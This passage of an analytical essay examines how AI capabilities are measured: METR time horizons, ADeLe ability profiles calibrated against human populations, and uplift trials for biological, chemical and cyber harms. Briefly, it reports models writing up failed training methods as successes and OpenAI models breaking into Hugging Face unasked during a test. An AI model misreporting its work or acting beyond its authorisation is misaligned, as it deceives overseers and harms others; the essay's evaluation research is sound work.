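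To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, and then runs each model on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

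This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and an added parameter, b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, its chance of success is 92% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 33% on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours, the time at which (t/h)^b equals 1/4.

If b is only 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 12 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to 45 minutes. If b were 0, the model would succeed half the time on tasks of any length, and knowing how long a task takes humans would not help predict whether the model succeeds. So b roughly measures how well the human order of difficulty applies to the model, although most people who quote METR's results mention only h.

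The horizons have grown steadily enough to make the critics' case look overstated. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists them as about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. If human time had nothing to do with difficulty for models, we would not expect better models to keep succeeding at longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that measuring these capabilities has become harder.

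The smooth curve can hide very uneven performance. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and at none that take two to four. METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies it should have failed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. The relevant range contained only 14 tasks, so chance results on a few of them could have caused the mismatch.

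Failures on easy tasks also distort the headline number. METR explains that they flatten the fitted curve, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one. A model that fails trivial tasks may therefore get a longer 50% horizon, whereas the sustained-performance rule would have roughly the opposite effect.

Even when tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for AI as for people, the gaps in difficulty between them differ. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, human time made little difference to how hard a task was for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute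 tasks to 5-hour tasks, although human time rises tenfold in both cases. In Stevens's terms, hours are a ratio scale for human time but not for AI ability.

The horizons of the newest models are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had about 230 tasks at the time, none longer than 30 hours, and often had to guess how long people would need for the longest ones. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change each horizon by a factor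 of 2.3.

A bigger difficulty is that the horizon depends on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that forecasters infer from METR's measure with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred figures are extrapolations from other benchmarks, so METR's own measurements might show a smaller gap, but the gap would still matter unless it shrank enormously. The horizon is also far shorter when a model can't write out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covered 43 benchmarks, put GPT-5.5's horizon under that condition at about three minutes.

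Human difficulty predicts AI's average success rate fairly well within one kind of work under fixed conditions, so the critics are wrong if they mean that it is uninformative about AI. It is much less useful for decisions about a single task, or about work that differs from what the testers measured, and those are the decisions for which people usually consult a tier.

Supporters can also object that the critics compare AI with an imaginary person who is always reliable. People perform unevenly, as the pattern test showed, and they become less reliable on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a fairer measure, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's 50% measure over the same period. ErnestScribbler likewise found that counting people's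 failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

This is a fair complaint about how people score ability, but it does less to defend the inference from a tier. People's abilities are at least uneven in familiar ways. On the picture version of the box test, people clustered near the top, while the models' scores ran from 0 to 1. An employer can also ask a person about their gaps, since most experts know roughly what they can't do and have some reason to admit it. Fable 5 and Sol wrote up their failed training methods as successes, and Epoch AI's researchers found out only by checking the work themselves.

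## The view that one ladder should become several calibrated scales

You can accept that a single tier hides a model's gaps and still use levels. Language testers rate a diplomat's reading and speaking separately, and José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou, Peter Romero and colleagues similarly want to measure many AI abilities separately. They would keep people as the reference point and use human test results to check what each level means.

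### From a question to a profile

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The method starts with the test questions, not the models. The researchers picked 18 dimensions on which a question can be demanding, drawing on research into the minds of people, animals and machines.

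| Kind of dimension | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | 11 | Logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowing what you don't know, understanding other minds |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, social sciences, everyday facts |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the question is, and how long a competent person would need |

The last row stops testers from confusing different kinds of difficulty. Ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require more arithmetic skill. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

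Each of the 18 dimensions has a written rubric, with levels from 0 (not needed to answer the question) to 5+ and three example questions per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, apply every rubric to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 cases and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, slightly higher than the 0.83 among the five raters before the discussion. The raters disagreed partly because some questions were beyond their expertise, so the check is presumably weakest for the hardest questions.

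To measure a model's ability on one dimension, the researchers keep only the questions that have no higher level on any other dimension. They plot the share the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for natural science.

The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding copies of the level 5 questions to the test would lower that score to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same. The ability also doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model, unlike a rank or a percentile.

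This is a lenient way to define a level, because a model with an ability of 4 fails half the questions at level 4. If the curve has a slope of 1, a pass mark of 70%, like the one the US military uses for language tests, would lower Llama's level from 4.3 to about 3.5.

A well-known test of whether children understand that other people can be mistaken provides a worked example. Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Suppose it is also level 1 for verbal comprehension and level 0 for natural science, and we want to predict whether a model will answer correctly. The last column of the table uses the Rasch formula again, 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand)).

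| Dimension | Question's demand | Model's ability | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Understanding other minds | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Natural science | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The model will probably fail, and we can tell why. Better verbal comprehension would hardly help, whereas raising its understanding of other minds to 4 would lift that chance to 50%. Averages would have pointed the wrong way, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the question's demands only 1.25. (The 73% is a quirk of the formula. Nobody fails a question for lack of arithmetic if it needs none.)

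The same ratings show which abilities existing benchmarks test. One set of civil service exam questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also demands a good deal of most other abilities. A developer who reported the score as a measure of reasoning would therefore be reporting a mixture of abilities.

### How well the profiles predict new results

A level is useful if it helps predict performance on tasks nobody has tried. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings alone whether the model would answer correctly. They then repeated the test after leaving whole tasks out of the training, and finally whole benchmarks.

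They scored the predictions using AUROC, the chance that the program rated a randomly chosen question the model got right as a more likely success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The table adds a comparison from the version of the paper published in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o simply rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

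| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The profiles clearly beat the single ladder on familiar tasks, and they hold up better on new material than a much more resource-intensive method that nobody can interpret. But on new benchmarks the single ladder still achieves about four fifths of the profiles' improvement over a coin toss, so most of what the separate scales capture there is that some questions are harder than others.

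It is also unclear that anyone needs 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from six of the ratings, including the one for guessing. They advise against dropping the rest, because the most useful ratings differ between families of models. (Whether a general factor lies behind most of them is a separate question.)

Safety testers should care most about the last column, since a real attack will look even less like the training questions than a new benchmark does. The accuracy there also fell most for the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. The researchers think this is mainly because their questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands.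 They also cite a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

That shortage also affects the ability scores. To keep the curves sensible, the researchers added an imaginary data point at level 20, where they assumed every model fails, and gave it half the total weight. This makes little difference to a weak model, but some scores in the study were already above 5, where there were no questions to test them, and today's models are far stronger than o1. The researchers propose a second rubric to split level 5+ into levels 5 to 10+.

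### Which humans?

The levels so far describe questions in words. To say that a model is above or below people, we have to measure how people do, which is usually done poorly. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to test whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdsourcing workers. These groups are mostly Western, educated and fairly rich. Researchers also sometimes give the people and the models different questions, or don't report how uncertain the human score is.

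Rating AI on a single scale produces contradictory headlines. On one set of PhD-level science questions, specialists averaged about 70% and leading models scored 85% to 88%. On a test of web research, the best AI agents reached 50% to 70% of human performance. Both results can be right, but neither supports a general claim that AI is above or below "human level".

Romero and colleagues propose using everybody. If p is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

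L = −log_B(p),

where B, the base, is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Suppose 1% of people would succeed. With a base of 10, the level is 2, because 1% is one in 10². With a base of 4, the same question is at about level 3.3, because 4 multiplied by itself 3.3 times is roughly 100. So a "level 3" means nothing in terms of people until we know the base.

Zhou and colleagues had assumed a base of 10 for every dimension, as a rule of thumb that they took partly from statistics on how many people reach each stage of education. Romero and colleagues tried to estimate the base from test results. They used text-only questions from five sources:

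- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds (57 countries in the 2009 round)
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 9 to 14
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles, whose main sample had an average age of 26 and was about 75% American
- UK Biobank, a health study that gave a two-minute reasoning test to British adults aged 40 to 69
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 British and American residents answered

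None of these groups represents humanity, so the researchers used language models to estimate how the whole world would perform. In one PISA question, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers gave the models the question, the pupils' success rate and a description of the pupils, then asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed in 2025, allowing for things like age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

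### Whether a language model can stand in for humanity

Nobody can check that answer, because nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead gave models the results of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and had them predict the known result for everyone who took the test. The fair baseline is to assume that the whole group would score the same as the subgroup.

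| Test | Model's average error | Error from doing nothing | Model's correlation with the truth | Correlation from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9–11 points | Not given | 0.76–0.83 | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The models roughly halved the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS their predictions ordered the questions less accurately than the unadjusted scores did. The inaccurate predictions were concentrated in particular countries. Predictions correlated with the true values at about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and at about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

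Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, and they expect better models to fix it. They may be right, but most people live outside the countries where the method worked. The real task is also to extrapolate from 13-year-olds to everyone alive, which is much harder than extrapolating from Korean 13-year-olds to all 13-year-olds in TIMSS, as in the test. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, since the test questions and many of the results are public.

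The resulting bases vary enormously. The last column shows how much rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 5, which is the base raised to the fourth power.

| Dimension | Estimated base | Rarer by level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 32 | 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 times |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *10,000 times* |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times |
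| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times |

The odds of failing the hardest quantitative questions, which ADeLe labels "very high", are estimated at only nine times the odds of failing the easiest ones, which is hard to believe. The figure is probably this low because tests for schoolchildren contain few questions at levels 4 and 5, so the estimates depend on a handful of them. For understanding other minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, with success more common at higher levels, which the researchers attribute to a lack of examples. They interpret the low bases as a sign that the upper levels of those rubrics are too easy.

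The most interesting result depends heavily on the bases. Romero and colleagues report that current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in its other abilities once the scales share a common human reference, but they don't publish the models' levels. The result fits most people's experience of chatbots. However, if a model climbs from level 1 to level 5 in both knowledge and quantitative reasoning, it overtakes far more of humanity in knowledge simply because the base is 5.1 for knowledge and 1.7 for quantitative reasoning. Better human data could change the bases enough to shrink the gap or reverse it.

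The scale's reference group is also odd. It is the world's population, which includes babies and people with dementia, so "human level" is easier for a machine to reach than it would be if the group were healthy adults. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the choice hardly matters, just as it hardly matters what the metre was originally based on. Once the scale exists, any group can be placed on it, including graduate students. This is a good reply if the scale is sound, since a threshold could then refer to nurses or chemists and still use the same units.

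### What it would mean to double a level

Zhou and colleagues make the bolder claim that their levels form a ratio scale, which has a true zero and meaningful proportions, as length does. They want to be able to say that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3.

As a measure of rarity, the formula comes close to being a ratio scale. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same constant, which is the change Stevens allowed for a ratio scale. Doubling a level also has a clear meaning. With a base of 10, going from level 2 to level 4 means going from one person in 100 to one in 10,000.

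The zero point causes more trouble. Romero and colleagues write the original ADeLe rule as L = log_B(√B / p), which puts every question half a level higher than their own formula does. Our two questions are then at 2.5 and 4.5, so the harder one's level is 1.8 times the other's instead of twice. Shifting the zero point is harmless on an interval scale but not on a ratio scale. If the population used for p includes babies, no question can reach zero anyway, because no question is answered correctly by everybody.

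Zhou and colleagues offer a second interpretation, in which doubling a question's level halves the log odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure). The curve they fit doesn't do this. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log odds are 4 minus the level, so going from level 1 to level 2 lowers them from 3 to 2, not to 1.5. Each extra level subtracts the same amount, so the curve at most supports treating the levels as equal steps.

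A more general objection comes from *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It distinguishes the link between a score and whatever the test measures from the link between what the test measures and what we care about. Loose links are enough for ranking, so if you beat me on a maths test, you are probably better at maths. But measuring how much better requires both links to be almost as tight as a law of nature. Somebody who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast, but getting 6 out of 10 on a maths test rather than 4 doesn't make somebody 50% better at maths.

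The essay adds a reason to doubt that METR's time horizons are a ratio scale for AI ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which nobody believes. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about human testing, where the equal steps on a scale tend to come from the statistical model rather than from any discovery about minds.

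So the ratio claim fails, at least for now. This affects thresholds less than it might seem, because a trigger depends only on whether a model is past a certain point. It is a bigger problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, or about whether a model exceeds people by more in reasoning than in knowledge.

### Rare skills and dangerous ones

Even a perfect measure of a skill's rarity would not fully measure its danger. Fewer than a million people speak Welsh, so answering a simple question in Welsh is at about level 4 for humanity on a scale with base 10. Measuring rarity as a share of the world's population doesn't distinguish people who couldn't learn a skill from people who never had a reason to. Many people could write a plausible email asking a stranger for money, but the worry about AI is that it can write ten million of them. The risk of misuse depends on how scarce the skill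 is among people who want to do harm and how much damage it allows.

Rarity is more relevant when a threshold mentions scarce experts, but the scale doesn't extend far enough to cover them. With a base of 10, level 5 is one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a few hundred leading specialists. If there are 300 of them among 8 billion people, their level is about 7.4, far above any level that the rubrics describe or that the calibration tests could measure.

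The abilities in the rubrics also don't quite match the ones involved in threats. ADeLe's "natural sciences" covers everything from astronomy to ecology. A developer could remove most of the virology from a model's training data and still see a high level for natural science, because the model would know plenty of physics. A model's profile can therefore be jagged even within a single dimension. The curves of success against question level partly reveal this. A model's level predicts a lot when its success falls steeply as the question level rises, as it does for attention. The curves for social science are much flatter, so a model's level there is a weaker guide to which questions it will get right.

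The choice of questions further narrows what ADeLe measures. The researchers wanted answers that a computer could grade, so they left out tasks that need long answers or have several good ones. The models worked only with text. An attack on a company network takes dozens of steps and making a pathogen takes manual skill, but no ADeLe dimension covers either requirement. A high level in logic and formal science might be necessary for planning an attack, so a low level could be reassuring. But GPT-4o correctly answered several questions that both it and the human raters had put at level 5, including one on how to serve legal papers on a university. A tester who had used the rating to rule out success would have been wrong.

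Zhou and colleagues call "safety" demands a promising direction for future work. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors hopes to extend the method from what a model can do to what it tends to do, and thinks this could help test whether developers can keep models under control. Someone could certainly write a rubric for evading surveillance or sabotaging an experiment, but calibrating it to the world's population would be much harder because no country tests its 15-year-olds on these skills.

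## The view that thresholds should rest on what people can do with the model

Supporters of thresholds based on uplift want to describe what a model changes, whereas even a well-calibrated virology scale describes only the model. A chatbot that answers like a professor adds little danger if the same answers are in any university library, but a much less knowledgeable one could be very dangerous if it supplied the one thing a terrorist group lacked. On this view, a threshold should name a kind of person and a harm, and a model crosses it when that person can cause that harm with the model but not without it.

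*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "uplift" for beneficial gains as well as harmful ones, so a model that helps someone fix a boiler gives them uplift.

Carter Musheno, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains the idea with ladders and gates in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs of the ladder are expertise, money, equipment and accomplices. A state or a criminal gang already has many of these, and AI can provide some of the rest. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges. Musheno wants the US government to test what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

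Risk-management researchers reach a similar view from engineering. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A model's rank measures neither. The paper cites Campos and colleagues and Wisakanto and colleagues, who have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. Zhang (2026) goes further in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result unless it specifies the actor.

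The best evidence that a model's rank can differ from the uplift it provides comes from a trial that measured both. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with little or no relevant training write plans for fictional attacks, some with a search engine and some with an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans.

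| Type of weapon | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The study's bar for expert-level instruction was 10%, so a threshold based on that bar would have flagged all four types. The chemical and radiological ratings are almost identical, yet only the radiological plans improved enough to count. The rule for what counts is strict, and the model did improve some aspects of the revised chemical plans. Amazon, which ran the study with Nemesys Insights, then added safeguards. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

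### Multiplying through the stages

A risk model puts this view into numbers. You divide a harmful project into stages that must all succeed, estimate the chance of success at each stage with and without AI, and multiply the chances separately for each case. The numbers below are invented.

| | No AI | Model A | Model B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
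| Stage 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stage 3 | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole project | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

Model B leads to more successes than Model A, even though it adds fewer percentage points. Model A raises success at stage 1 by 60 points, but almost everybody still fails at stage 3, so 1,000 attempts produce four successes instead of one. Model B adds only 19 points, but 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes because the improvement is at stage 3, where people get stuck. If stage 3 were impossible without Model B, Model A alone would not add any successes.

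The last column is a reason not to dismiss Model A. Once something else, such as a better model or a skilled recruit, enables people to complete stage 3, Model A's help adds 60 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of three. A developer who had checked only whether Model A got people through the whole project would have missed this.

The same arithmetic shows why uplift has to be stated for a particular kind of user. Suppose an expert's chances at the three stages are 80%, 80% and 50%, and a model raises them to 90%, 90% and 60%. The expert's overall chance rises from 32% to 49%, which is about 1.5 times as high, whereas Model A made the novice four times as likely to succeed. But the expert gains 17 successes per 100 attempts and the novice gains 0.3. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states, which may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute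 ones, and recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. Which group matters more also depends on how many of its members want to cause harm, which tests of a model can't measure.

### What the trials found

On written work, the effects are large. AISI gave people with doctorates or similar experience two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on laboratory science. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in biology, or roughly 61% of the marks. The questions are deliberately hard, so "above PhD level" here means scoring higher than experts who earned less than half the marks.

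AISI also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate on eight biology benchmarks as novices without them, and that the models did even better alone.

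Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out for themselves how to complete a set of tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial. The table uses figures from the trial and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

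| Core task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the bottom row represents only four people in one group and five in the other. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models seemed to help people get further, since the group with access to them was ahead at 21 of 22 smaller steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

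These results also show a difficulty with risk models. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each one. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0% with models and 1.2% without. Both figures are far below the actual rates, and the group without models in fact did better. The figures are too low partly because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so the multiplication counts cell growing twice. But leaving out the first task only raises them to 2.9% and 2.2%. Apparently people who managed one hard task were also more likely to manage another. A modeller therefore needs the success rate at each stage among people who completed the earlier ones, which is harder to measure.

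Hacking trials have had similar results. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Models made little statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest attack, completion rose by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, perhaps because the models mainly helped them get started. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

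There is less evidence for newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a hypothetical plan for making a dangerous virus. The novices used either Reflection's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial was very small, the results included a significant outlier, and comparing two models can't show how much either one helps compared with using no model. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

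Uplift can change a lot from one model to the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

### Why gains on paper might not reach the laboratory

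Part of the gap may arise because the same increase in odds adds proportionally fewer people when more could already succeed. If 10% of novices could write a feasible protocol unaided, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 34%, more than three times as many people, but if 60% could, it would raise that to 88%, about one and a half times as many. Hong and colleagues' participants also had eight weeks to look for instructions online, so a good protocol may have been easier for them to get than for people in a short writing exercise.

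The laboratory trial could also have missed a real effect. Its design assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore can't rule out a modest benefit. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one AISI found for protocols.

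A popular explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, such as knowing when dough has been kneaded enough. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit skill, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that poor manual skill was the main problem. It re-examines the transcripts and notebooks of the participants who had models. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose their materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that the practical work was the obstacle. But the notebooks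 showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice.

Novices also have trouble noticing wrong advice. Experts write most benchmark questions, using the correct terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or whether the answer makes sense. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, and people who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells. AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its internal studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. That might only be because persistent people ask more questions and finish more tasks.

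The remaining explanation is that the models were too old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle badly written prompts better. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks.

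If tacit skill was the main barrier, repeating the trial with today's models should give much the same result, but if bad advice was, novices should now do noticeably better. I think the transcripts make the second outcome a good deal more likely, but only a new trial can confirm it.

### What the trials leave out

If a threshold depends on a trial, developers can't tell whether a model has crossed it until the trial ends. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's co-authors reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial like this before each release.

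The co-author proposes running thorough trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do with a model. This seems sensible, especially since adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. But the proposal relies on the developer being able to strengthen safeguards after release, and nobody can do that for a model that people have already downloaded.

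Trials also cover few harms. The laboratory trial tested only whether novices could carry out established procedures. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns whether AI helps a team of specialists design a new weapon. To test that, researchers would have to recruit the specialists and decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before. Even for novices, it is unclear whether trials make AI look more or less dangerous than it is. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to build, but the attacker might also have longer than eight weeks to learn how to get good answers from a model.

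The biggest gap in this view is harm that a model causes without anyone's help. The participants in the hacking trial were still struggling with their attacks in January 2026. By April, Claude Mythos Preview could complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks by itself. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although no one had asked them to. Musheno handles such cases by letting the model itself be the actor on the ladder. That is reasonable, but it brings back the problems of measuring the model's own abilities.

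### Tiers for the people

Thresholds based on uplift still need tiers, because developers have to specify whom the model helps. Many policies are vague about this. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' policies and found that several, including Nvidia's, describe no attacker. The AI company Magic, by contrast, imagines a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

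Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing product | Does things nobody thought possible |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a handful | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large permanent facilities |
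| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, so there are 12,500 possible attacker profiles. No developer will test them all, but the grid at least makes developers state which few they tested. It can also describe attackers who rank high on some attributes and low on others, such as a small extremist cell with little money but plenty of knowledge and time.

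Knowledge is harder to check than a budget or a deadline. Zhang bases the knowledge tiers partly on the Dreyfus model, which has no cut scores. A person in the third tier can plan an approach, while one in the fourth can carry it out and fix problems independently. Zhang doesn't provide an exam to distinguish them.

Researchers therefore choose participants by criteria they can verify. For the biological part of Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. They set no minimum for the nuclear part. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, whatever they had studied. A biology graduate has a basic technical background under Anthropic's threshold, but could not have joined the biological part of Amazon's trial.

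Tiers are better justified for people than for models, because people usually learn these skills in order. Someone who can fix a failed experiment, for example, can almost certainly follow a protocol. But nobody has calibrated attacker tiers the way language testers calibrate their levels. Until somebody does, the "novices" in an uplift trial will be the people who answered its advertisement and met its entry rules.

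## Whether AI capability has one main dimension

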